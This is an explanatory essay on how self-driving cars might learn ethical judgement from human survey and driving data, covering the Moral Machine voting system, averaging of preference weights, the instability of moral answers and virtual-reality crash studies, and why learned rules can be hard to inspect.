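# Teaching self-driving cars ethical judgement from human data, and why the learned rules are hard to inspect

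## Programmed ethics, learned ethics and the meaning of opacity

A self-driving car's software chooses the speed and path that a human driver would otherwise choose. Many of these choices are partly ethical because they affect how much danger other people face. Engineers can write ethical rules into the software. They can also have it learn rules from records of what people judged right or how they drove. Learned rules are often hard to interpret, even for the engineers who built the car.

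A self-driving car may come up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches in the opposite lane. A wide pass gives the cyclist more room but brings the two cars closer together, and a tight pass does the reverse. Waiting behind the cyclist is safer for nearly everyone but delays the passengers. In an example with invented numbers, the tight pass puts three units of expected harm (the chance of a crash multiplied by its severity) on the cyclist and one on the people in the cars, while the wide pass puts one on the cyclist and three on the people in the cars. The total is four either way, but the software's choice of path determines who carries the risk, whether or not a programmer considered it.

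For this reason Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, treat even the choice of following distance as an ethical matter. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), most planning methods calculate risk only from the car's own side or assume that it is the same for every road user, which is plainly wrong for a cyclist. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a test close to the example above, with a cyclist ahead and dense traffic in the opposite lane. A learned driver without ethical constraints steered sideways until its predicted time to collision with the cyclist became infinite, then immediately tried to overtake through an uncomfortably small gap. A version with ethical constraints stayed behind the cyclist throughout. Time to collision is a measure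 of safety, but it leaves out most of what makes a close pass wrong. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes that a person's exposure to risk should depend on vulnerability, voluntariness and consent, none of which time to collision takes into account.

### Where written rules stop

The usual terms for the ways of building ethics into a machine come from *Moral Machines*, by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen. Wong and Simon (2020) summarise the three approaches in *Thinking about 'ethics' in the ethics of AI*. In a top-down approach, programmers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the machine. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns right and wrong from its surroundings or from examples. A hybrid approach combines the two. For the cyclist, a top-down design might contain a line of code setting a minimum gap of 1.5 metres.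 A bottom-up design would learn a gap from thousands of recorded passes, or from people's ratings of them, without a programmer specifying it. A hybrid might learn the gap from the same records but have a written rule that blocks anything under a metre.

Written rules have the advantage that people can read them, and engineers can sometimes verify formally that a machine will stay within them, as Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) note in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*. But it is hard to write rules for every situation. Wallach (2007) argues in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that a designer may be able to list every option for a simple machine in a narrow setting, but that more autonomous machines will meet more possibilities than any designer can work out beforehand. In *Ethical Decision Making During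 Automated Vehicle Crashes*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014) considers it fairly futile to keep adding rules for cars, since there will always be freak accidents and new road designs. Rules also need interpretation. A car that took literally a rule against harming people could not brake hard to avoid a crash, because hard braking can give its passengers whiplash. Traffic law offers limited help because words such as "safe" and "obstruction" mean different things in different situations, as Lim and Taeihagh point out.

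Rules can also conflict. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented 18 experts on automated vehicles with such a case. A cyclist is riding at half the car's speed on a road with a solid double yellow line. The opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Crossing the line would break the law but leave the cyclist plenty of room. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule. A programmer could settle this case by ranking the rules in advance, but the ranking is itself a rule that might not work in a later case.

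According to Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) in *Why Machine Ethics?*, the general problem is that the principles philosophers propose often lead to incompatible recommendations or to none. They also distinguish hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, from soft constraints, which may give way to other goals.

A single harm formula avoids conflicts between rules and brings troubles of its own. Goodall gives a simple version:

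$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the set of outcomes that could follow from one path, *s(x)* is the severity of outcome *x*, and *P(x | X)* is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path. The software calculates the sum for each path and chooses the path with the lowest. The sum doesn't account for who suffers the harm, so the tight pass and the wide pass, at four units each, count as equally good. This rule can also lead to perverse choices. If the car had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is likely to suffer less.

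Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Moral Machines* quotes and disputes Wallach and Allen's conclusion that top-down ethical theorising is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". The reviewer points to Pereira and Saptawijaya, who took one widely shared principle, that harm as a side effect is easier to justify than harm as a means, and programmed it in logic. Their program could give reasons that people understood. This is a fair objection to the claim that nobody can compute top-down ethics. But the program dealt with trolley problems, which are thought experiments with few possible actions and known outcomes, so it does little to show that programmed rules could cover the situations cars meet on real roads.

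### Three claims about learning

Lim and Taeihagh state the case for learning together with the case against it. Their account contains three claims:

- Learning from past driving and from human judgements can offset the limits of programmed rules.
- A learning system may override the constraints that programmers gave it.
- Learning can make the car's decisions more opaque.

These claims come from other scholars' arguments, not from trials on cars, so the systems that engineers and psychologists have since built and studied are a useful check on them.

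The claim about offsetting is plausible in outline, because records of human driving contain many situations that no rule-writer thought of. The only way to tell whether the software draws the right lesson from them is to see how it behaves in cases that the written rules left open.

Whether the learned part of the system can override an ethical constraint depends on how engineers build the constraint. If a separate piece of code blocks every pass closer than a metre, the learned part cannot override it, and the car would break the rule only through a fault in that code or in its perception. A penalty is a weaker constraint. Chaput and colleagues describe a method by Wu and Lin that adds a reward for doing the task to a reward for behaving like an average human. In such a sum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the ethical part. Lim and Taeihagh also worried that a self-learning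 system might temporarily shift its goal and behave unethically in order to learn from the result. This applies mainly to a car that keeps learning on public roads.

They argue that opacity makes bias, errors and ethically questionable rules harder to find than in programmed cars, because nobody knows the logic behind rules that the software made for itself. Whether this is true depends on which kind of opacity is meant.

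### Goodall's three stages

Five years earlier, Goodall had proposed a way to get the benefit of learning while keeping written rules. He was writing about crashes a car can no longer avoid, but most of his reasoning also applies to ordinary driving.

His plan starts with written rules alone. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would publicly agree on rules containing only widely accepted principles: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users should be protected first. A numerical safety measure would decide between options the rules ranked equally. Where the rules ran out or conflicted, the car would brake and evade.

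The next stage adds learning, and the software for it did not exist in 2014. Engineers would train a neural network on simulations and on recordings of crashes and near-crashes. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. People would score the possible actions as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash. The written rules would still set the limits, and the network would handle only the situations they did not cover.

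In the last stage, the car would have to explain its decisions in words. Goodall looked to research on rule extraction, the attempt to translate what a neural network has learned into statements a person can follow. He expected only partial success, because some decisions do not match any rule accurately and some extracted rules are too complicated to help.

Goodall advised against using learned ethics without human-designed rules to constrain it. His main reason was that a system trained on human conduct may copy "how humans behave rather than what they believe". For example, a driver might shove a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to escape a collision, but few people would defend that as a rule. Training on too narrow a set of cases could also teach the network things that nobody intended. Finally, a manufacturer has a commercial reason to favour its own passengers, and it could hide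 that bias in a network, where only an analysis of long-term crash trends would reveal it.

### Two kinds of data and three ways to learn from them

Goodall's contrast between belief and behaviour corresponds to two kinds of training data. Judgement data, such as survey answers or ratings of manoeuvres, record what people say a car should do. The best-known collection is the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people choose whom a car should hit. Driving data record what human drivers did, using video and measurements of speed, steering and position.

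Driving data include bad driving, and Chaput and colleagues doubt that records of ordinary behaviour show much ethics at all, since people speed and act out of spite. Judgement data avoid this problem, but a survey only shows which answer is popular, and Wong and Simon argue that popularity does not justify anything. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) trace part of the confusion to the word "values", which can mean what people happen to prefer or principles that someone could reasonably defend. People also cannot put everything they know into words. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, reviews the argument that much moral behaviour is automatic, such as a split-second swerve. A questionnaire will tend to miss that kind of knowledge, while a recording of someone passing a cyclist may contain it, mixed with impatience and habit.

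Engineers can train a driving system on such records in several ways. One is imitation learning, in which the system learns to reproduce what people did in recorded situations. According to Goodall, an early example was Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from two minutes of human driving. Imitation learning does not require anyone to explain why the driver acted, and it copies the driver's faults as readily as the driver's skill.

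A reward model is a learned function that scores actions by how much people are likely to approve of them. Engineers fit it to human ratings, then use it to train the driving software by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which actions that earn high scores become more likely. If the reward model reflects the ratings incorrectly, the driving software will learn the same mistake.

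Inverse reinforcement learning works back from observed behaviour to the goals and trade-offs that would explain it. From many recordings of drivers passing cyclists, it might estimate how much delay drivers will accept to give a cyclist another half metre of space. Different trade-offs can produce the same behaviour, so the estimate depends partly on what the engineers assumed.

*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) classifies inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback, which commonly uses a reward model, as bottom-up ways of inferring moral preferences. Engineers can apply such methods to one part of a car's software or to nearly all of it, as Tesla did when it replaced programmed driving code with a learned driving system.

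### Four meanings of opacity

Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, defines opacity as a barrier between engineers and a system they have made that is too complex for any one person to understand fully. People arguing about self-driving cars use the word for at least four different complaints, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

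Learned ethics is sometimes called opaque because the software contains no readable rule. A neural network may keep a steady distance from cyclists even though that distance is not written anywhere in it as a number or a sentence. This opacity comes from the form in which the software stores what it learned, and other forms are possible. Chaput and colleagues describe GenEth, a program that learned from ethicists' decisions and produced a logical formula, which a person may be able to read if it is short enough.

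Opacity can also mean that people are unable to trace one decision to its causes. After a crash, for example, an investigator may want to know why the car moved left at that moment. Goodall writes that recorded data may allow researchers to recreate what the car did, but that even extensive testing of a neural network gives only a probabilistic understanding of how it works. Unless engineers know the cause, they cannot be sure they have fixed the fault. Even a readable rule would not be enough to explain the decision if the car had kept no record of what its sensors detected.

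Predicting a car's behaviour is a separate problem from understanding it. Engineers might predict the behaviour well after long testing without understanding it, or understand the car's parts and still fail to foresee what it will do on an unfamiliar road. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives predictable behaviour and decisions open to scrutiny as separate reasons to prefer programmed ethics.

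Learning can produce all three of these difficulties, but programmed machines can have them too. Allen and colleagues observed in 2006 that hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, so no person or group fully understands how it will respond to new inputs. Héder adds that the causes can also be physical. A hot processor has to slow down, so a car may recognise the same scene less well on a warm day. It is therefore fair to compare a learned driver with a programmed car as engineers actually build it, with all its layers of code and hardware.

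The remaining complaint, secrecy, comes from a company's choice not to disclose its rules, not from learning. A company can hide a ten-line rule, and it can publish a network that nobody can interpret. Lim and Taeihagh report that firms are reluctant to share data because of intellectual property concerns, and that Germany's 2017 ethical rules for automated vehicles call for the programming to be made public. Disclosure would reveal a written preference for the car's own passengers to anyone who read the code. If a neural network had learned the same preference, the public could still need years of crash records to find it, even with access to the whole program.

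## A car that follows the averaged votes of 1.3 million people

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere put the Moral Machine survey online in June 2016. A second team, with some of the same members, turned the answers of 1.3 million visitors into a program that could choose whom to hit when a car's brakes fail. The program learned its ethical rule entirely from those answers, but the rule is short enough for a person to read.

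### What the respondents saw

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical dilemma. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. Respondents saw a picture of each outcome under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on one, with no third option. They could press a button to read a description of the characters.

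Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, including athletes, executives, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, one was completely random and the other twelve tested gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives, two for each. The website also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether passengers were at risk, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

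The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. Respondents only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers and keeping the car on course. Countries mostly shared these preferences, but the strength varied. For example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan.

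The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent their countries. They also knew who would die under each choice, whereas a real car could only estimate who is in front of it and what a collision would do to them.

### From clicks to weights

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these decisions, made by 1,303,778 people. They intended their program as a last resort, for when a car has no technical way to avoid a crash and no legal rule settles what to do. Written rules would therefore come first, as in Goodall's plan.

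The program describes each outcome by a list of 23 numbers, *x*. Twenty of them count the characters who would die, by type. The other three record whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total. Each voter has a matching list of 23 weights, *β*. The program multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get the outcome's score for that voter, written $\beta^\top x$. A weight for girls would normally be negative, because it applies to the number of girls who would die.

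People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds some random variation to each score. The probability that a voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta^\top (x - z)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.8 gives about 79%, and −2 gives about 2%. For each voter, the software looks for the weights that make their answers most probable.

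A car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the researchers combined them beforehand by averaging the weights of all *N* voters:

$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

When a dilemma arises, the car scores each outcome in the set *A* of those still possible and chooses the highest:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in A}\ \bar{\beta}^\top x$$

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their model. In general, different rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. One rule might count only first places, for example, while the Borda count gives points for every place in a ranking.

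The proof relies on a relation called swap-dominance. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C. Take any ranking with A above B, such as A, C, B, and exchange A and B to get B, C, A. If the original ranking has at least as much support as the exchanged one, and this is true for every ranking with A above B, then A swap-dominates B. In the model, an outcome with a higher average score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. Any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for rising in someone's ranking, must then include the highest-scoring outcome among its winners. The car can therefore find a winning outcome by calculating the average scores, without holding an election.

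However, the proof applies to the votes that the single averaged model would generate. The 1.3 million separate models might vote differently.

### When the average departs from the votes

In an invented example, the only difference between outcomes A and B is that A has one unit of a feature and B has none. Two voters have a weight of +0.8 on that feature, and a third has a weight of −2.

| | Weight | Modelled probability of choosing A |
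|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +0.8 | 79% |
| Voter 2 | +0.8 | 79% |
| Voter 3 | −2.0 | 2% |
| Expected vote of the three | | 53% |
| One model with the averaged weight | −0.13 | 45% |

The averaged weight is negative, so the system picks B, even though the modelled voters would give A an expected 53% of the vote. This happens because a large weight can move the average a long way while barely changing the vote. If the third voter's weight were −4 instead of −2, their probability of choosing A would fall only from 2% to almost zero, but the average would fall from −0.13 to −0.8.

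The weights measure how consistently a person's answers follow a feature, not how much the person cares about it. Someone who saved the cat every time as a joke would get a very large weight for cats. This weakens the argument that picking B is right because strong feelings should count for more.

The size of the weights is also uncertain because the model has 23 weights, but voters answered only about 14 questions each on average. With fewer answers than weights, some set of weights usually fits all of a voter's answers, and doubling every weight fits even better. The paper's formula doesn't limit this growth, so a voter's influence on the average may depend partly on when the fitting software stopped.

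Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a summary that matched the average of the voters' modelled rankings. They found no straightforward way to compute it, so they matched the average scores instead, knowing this was an approximation. They then tested how much accuracy each step lost.

To test the learning step, the researchers invented 20 voters with known weights on ten features and had them choose among five outcomes. The learned weights produced the same winner as the true weights in 84.3% of cases with 30 answers from each voter, and in 92.4% with 100 answers. When the researchers doubled the number of features to 20, accuracy with 30 answers fell to 74.6%. The real survey had more than 20 features and only about 15 answers per voter.

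On the real data they could test only the averaging. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten, so conflicts like the one in the example seem uncommon in practice. But both choices came from models, so these agreement rates measure how well the averaged model matches the modelled voters and leave open how well those voters' models match the people who clicked.

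The researchers accept that 14 answers may be too few, and they cite later work led by Richard Kim that predicted Moral Machine answers better by letting the voters' models share information. They also cite a related project with a Pittsburgh food charity, where many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. That is better evidence that the method can learn what people think, though the project involved a few dozen well-informed people deciding where donated food should go.

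Averaging also puts minorities at a disadvantage. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a simplified population with a majority and a minority, each unanimous. They gave everyone weights of the same overall size, so that nobody could gain influence through large weights as the third voter did above. The minority still won less than its share of the choices on which the groups disagreed, and that share shrank as its views diverged from the majority's. By their formula, a minority of 25% that agrees with the majority on half of all choices wins about 20% of the disputes. If the groups agree on only a sixth of all choices, it wins about 9%.

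Feffer and colleagues also considered what would happen if people knew their answers would program cars. Each group could then exaggerate to pull the average towards its own view. In their model, whenever the groups' answers reached a stable point, the majority won every dispute.

The result also depends on who counts as a voter. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a 2026 paper on collective consent, uses Moral Machine weights in its experiments but treats each of 137 countries as one voter. Noothigattu and colleagues counted each person as a voter, so a country where the website was popular had more influence on their average.

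### Reading the learned rule

This system learned its ethical rule from human data, but the rule can still be inspected because it is just a list of 23 weights. If the car recorded the features it detected, an investigator could repeat the calculation by hand and see which feature decided the car's choice. Engineers could also predict its choice in a dilemma that no respondent saw. If a regulator objected to a weight, an engineer could change it.

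Some of the weights are objectionable. Ariel Procaccia, one of the designers, told The Outline (*What would the average human do?*) that the system would kill one person to avoid killing two, a criminal to avoid killing someone who was not a criminal, and a homeless person to avoid killing someone with a home. The software learned the preference against homeless people from survey respondents' clicks, not from a programmed rule, and it came to light as soon as a journalist asked. A reader of the paper alone could not have found it, because the paper doesn't print the 23 averaged weights, although Awad and colleagues made the survey data public.

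Even a short list of weights can mislead. One feature is the total number of characters, which is the sum of the 20 character counts. A weight of −0.5 on the total and −0.2 on girls has the same effect as no weight on the total and −0.7 on girls, if the other characters' weights also shift by −0.5. A reader who looked only at the weight on girls could misjudge how much the system protects them.

The list of 23 features also omits some things that mattered to respondents, including whether the car had to swerve, which the survey varied. Awad and colleagues mention that a respondent could follow a simple rule such as always letting the car go straight on. The model can't represent that person, whose answers would look like noise or like a preference about something else. Many philosophers see a moral difference between causing a death and allowing one, and the program can't learn that difference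 from features that leave it out.

Adding up weights also means that enough deaths of one kind can outweigh a death of any other kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dead dog has a weight of −0.1 and a dead man −0.7. The car would then kill the man to save eight dogs. Some respondents may believe that no number of dogs is worth a human life, but a weighted sum cannot express that as a strict rule. The survey never showed more than five characters in a group, so nobody voted on eight dogs, and the system would be extrapolating from votes on smaller groups.

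The weights don't include anyone's reasons, and averaging hides how much people disagreed. A weight near zero could mean that nobody cared about a feature, or that half the voters strongly favored it and half strongly opposed it.

### Can the average be wiser than the people?

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggest that combining many people's moral views "may result in a morally better system than that of any individual human", because individual mistakes may cancel out. For example, if one person is too harsh on jaywalkers and another is too lenient, the average can be closer to the truth than either view.

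The argument is easier to test when written out. Suppose there is a correct set of weights *β\**, which is already a large assumption. Each voter's weights then differ from it by an error *b* that everyone shares and an error *eᵢ* that is the voter's own:

$$\beta_i = \beta^{*} + b + e_i$$

If the personal errors are independent and average zero, averaging over 1.3 million people makes them about 1,100 times smaller but leaves *b* unchanged. Conitzer and colleagues are therefore right that averaging reduces what they call "idiosyncratic" mistakes, but a larger survey doesn't reduce a prejudice that most people share. The preference for killing the homeless person is probably an error of this kind.

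The survey's design may have produced other shared errors. Conitzer and colleagues note that the wording and order of dilemmas can consistently shift people's answers in one direction. *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* argues that the survey's framing of the choices ensures respondents will decide badly. The website invited people to compare characters by fitness and social status, and some may have treated those features as relevant only because the pictures emphasised them.

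The philosopher Hubert Etienne rejects the whole approach in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2020). According to Rigley's (2022) summary of the article, Etienne objects that the voters were disproportionately tech-savvy and that no one can be sure their clicks reflect what they sincerely think is right. They reacted without reasoning or debate, and Etienne denies that adding up uninformed beliefs can produce reasoned knowledge. Etienne also argues that a car is not a moral agent, so letting it decide breaks the chain of responsibility. In a talk about the same work, Etienne said that theories of computational social choice, the field that designs voting methods for computers, are a great danger to democracies.

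The bias in the sample is real, but a better survey could reduce it. The lack of debate is harder to fix, because people may change their minds after hearing the other side, and no calculation on their first answers can recover the views they would then hold. The objection about responsibility seems weaker against this system. The designers chose the features and the averaging method, and a manufacturer would choose to install the result, so there are still people to hold responsible. Rigley finds Etienne most convincing on the difference between describing what people believe and prescribing what they should do.

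The most general problem for the voting system is that, as Wong and Simon argue, popularity does not justify anything. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Outline that crowdsourcing makes a machine only as ethical or unethical as large numbers of people are.

The objection can also be made in terms of human-rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and it forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of that right on grounds such as sex or social origin. If cars in one country always struck the older person, older people there would have less protection than everyone else, and the right is meant to hold even if most respondents approved of taking it away. Germany's ethical rules for automated driving also ban choices based on personal features. The objection is strong against the weights for age, sex and status,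 and engineers could meet much of it by giving every human character the same weight. It is weaker against a general preference for fewer deaths, which doesn't single out any kind of person.

In the interview with The Outline, Procaccia called the system a proof of concept that was not ready for deployment. He defended it on democratic grounds, saying that democracy works overall even though people sometimes make decisions others disagree with. This argument differs from Conitzer's, because a fair vote can settle a dispute even if the majority is mistaken. But a vote is fair only if the electorate includes the people the decision affects and they know they are voting. The Moral Machine's visitors came to play what its creators call a "serious game", and many of the pedestrians such cars might hit never took part.

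One of the survey's creators writes in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* that the preferences it recorded are not meant to instruct programmers or regulators, and that the public can be ill-informed and biased. Awad and colleagues likewise say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They argue that a government that decides against giving children priority should at least know that most people disagree, so that it can explain its decision and prepare for the anger after a child dies.

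This is a good reason to run the survey, but it only partly answers the critics. The same paper ends with the hope that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has decided what is right. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan also helped to build the voting system, which uses the data in the way the Behavioral Scientist article warns against.

### Approving of a car and buying it

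Moral Machine respondents were asked what a car should do, but not whether they would want to own it. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan had already found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) that most people approved of cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save others, but would rather not buy or ride in one themselves.

The difference is easy to see when one person answers both kinds of question. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives language models a scenario in which you are in a car on a bridge with a family member and 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can either hit them or plunge into the river, killing you both. The model has to choose the more moral action, then estimate how likely it would be to buy a car programmed to stay on course.

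Someone can consistently approve of a rule and decline to buy a car that follows it. They may think that everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, yet be unwilling to be the only driver whose car does so. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the averaged weights in real cars, because customers could choose a rival car that protected its passengers first, and the people outside would bear the extra risk. Awad and colleagues accept that people's willingness to buy these cars will depend on whether they find the ethical rules palatable, but a survey of moral approval can't by itself predict what people will buy.

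### Whether people give the same answer twice

Averaging also assumes that each person has a view for the survey to measure. This is hard to test with the Moral Machine, because it draws its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities and a visitor would almost never see the same one twice. The best recent evidence comes from surveys about kidney transplants, which similarly ask people to choose between two patients.

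Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the patients and their features appeared. In easy cases, nearly everyone gave the same answer each time. In controversial cases, people departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time on average. Someone who tossed a coin would do so about 40% of the time, so most people had a view, but it wasn't fixed. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas closer to a car crash, where people had to say whether to sacrifice some lives to save others. Between 8% and 20% of participants switched sides.

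A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, confirmed the pattern. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, more often in harder cases. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were steady in both. The models also tended to get worse over time for the group that shifted.

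It is unclear what a designer should do about this. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. A designer would want to ignore tiredness and respect a considered change of mind, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to distinguish the two from the choices alone. Interviews can help. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their view on whether a patient's dependants should matter. The Moral Machine never asked respondents to justify an answer before they gave it.

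Unstable answers are probably a smaller problem for an average over 1.3 million people than for a model of one person. If people change their answers at random, the changes largely cancel out, as Noothigattu and colleagues expected. Boerstler and colleagues measured changes in individuals but did not test whether the overall result changed. In the voting system, inconsistent answers also lead to smaller weights, so people who find a dilemma hard have less influence than people who always click the same way.

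If many people changed their views in the same direction, the average would shift instead of the changes canceling out. Awad and colleagues collected people's answers before self-driving cars had faced such dilemmas on the road, and they expect preferences may change once the victims are real people with names. Etienne and Cova (2024), in *The more they think, the less they want*, raise the possibility that studying people's attitudes to self-driving cars also helps shape them. A car that used the 2017 weights would keep applying the old answers until someone ran the survey again.

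## Drivers' choices in virtual-reality crashes

Visitors to the Moral Machine saw each crash drawn from above and had no time limit. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), at Osnabrück University in Germany, put people in the driver's seat of a simulated car about to hit something. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, they argue that moral intuitions vary so much with context that a car's ethics should be based on decisions people make in the context the car will face. One of their examples is the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. In an earlier study, about 10% of participants who read the story endorsed pushing, while up to 70% of those who faced it in virtual reality pushed.

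The Osnabrück team recruited 105 people, mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a headset and drove down a two-lane suburban road until two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane. The driver could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact, but could not brake or drive between the lanes. Just before the collision, the scene froze and faded to black.

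The software picked each pair from an empty lane and 17 obstacles, including objects, animals, single people and groups. Everyone made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second, and the researchers recorded which obstacle the driver spared. They left out one person who had misunderstood the task and three who went against the model's prediction in more than half of their trials. Dropping people because they disagree with a model makes the model look more accurate, though three people cannot have changed the results much.

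### One value for each obstacle

The researchers wanted to know whether a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life", was enough to predict these choices. Leaving aside two small corrections for the car's lane, their obstacle model gives the probability that a driver spares A and hits B as

$$P(\text{spare } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two values. In the four-second trials the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that drivers will spare the boy 65.5% of the time. Only differences matter, and adding ten to every value would leave all the predictions unchanged.

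Sütfeld and colleagues compared this model with two others. The more complex one has a separate number for every possible pair, and the simpler one has a number for each of five categories: empty lane, objects, animals, single humans and groups. They repeatedly fitted each model to nine-tenths of the choices and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Accuracy with 4 seconds | Accuracy with 1 second |
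|---|---|---|---|
| One number per pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The pair model can represent circular preferences, which no list of values can capture. In the four-second data, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. But the data had only 909 choices across 153 pairs, or about six per pair, so this circle could easily be chance. The obstacle model did better partly because data were scarce, so its result is only modest evidence that people rank lives on a single scale.

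The category model predicted almost as well with far fewer parameters, and it did better on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. The researchers therefore rejected their hypothesis that distinctions within a category, such as age, would improve the predictions, although they still expected age to matter in a larger sample.

An accuracy above 90% is also weak evidence about choices between two people, because many of the random pairs paired a person with an object or an animal. The obstacle model predicts from its values for the man (2.12) and the woman (1.79) that drivers will hit the man 42% of the time when the two appear together. Drivers hit him in four of the five trials that paired them. Five trials are too few to refute the model, but a ranking of people would matter most in cases like these.

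Unlike the voting system, the model includes the car's starting lane. The size of the category model's lane term implies that drivers with four seconds to choose between two equally valued obstacles stayed in their lane about 62% of the time.

The model predicts that drivers would spare the boy about two times in three. A car that used the model to always protect the higher value would spare him every time, which would turn a mild tendency in the data into a fixed rule.

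### What one second does to a choice

The researchers used trials with an empty lane to count mistakes, since drivers had no reason to hit the only obstacle. Drivers hit it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to respond and in 12% when they had one. With one second instead of four, the obstacle model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points and the range of its values halved. Slow responses alone don't explain these results, because drivers changed lanes more often when they had less time.

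Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether the drivers' preferences had become less clear or the drivers had made more slips of the finger. A rough calculation suggests it was mostly slips. If they were as common in the other trials as in those with an empty lane, they would account for about eight of the 11 points. Slips also make the values inferred from the choices look closer together than they are. When 12% of choices are slips, a preference that everyone shares looks like one that only 88% share. A car trained on the one-second choices could therefore learn to value a person less, relative to a goat, than the drivers did.

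*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes a 2020 driving study by Samuel and colleagues in which drivers had two seconds to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one. Only 43% steered towards the one. When the alternative was to hit nobody, only 62.5% avoided the five. Hardly anyone can have preferred hitting five people to hitting none, so many of these drivers must have failed to see the clear path or to steer into it. The 43% is therefore a poor measure of what drivers thought was right.

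The Osnabrück researchers concluded that people are bad at making moral decisions quickly, even when they know one is coming, and that a car's software could often do better. This is a reasonable argument for letting software decide, but it also suggests that the software shouldn't be trained on people's fastest reactions.

### Should a car use the values?

The 2017 paper calls value-of-life models "a viable solution for real world applications in self-driving cars", though it adds that the study doesn't supply a finished one. It favors these models largely because they are simple. The public may trust a short list of values more than a neural network. Engineers could add the probability of injury, which would help a car weigh the near-certain death of a dog against a 5% risk of injuring a person. They could also test a few obstacles and estimate values for the rest, such as people aged between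 a child and an adult.

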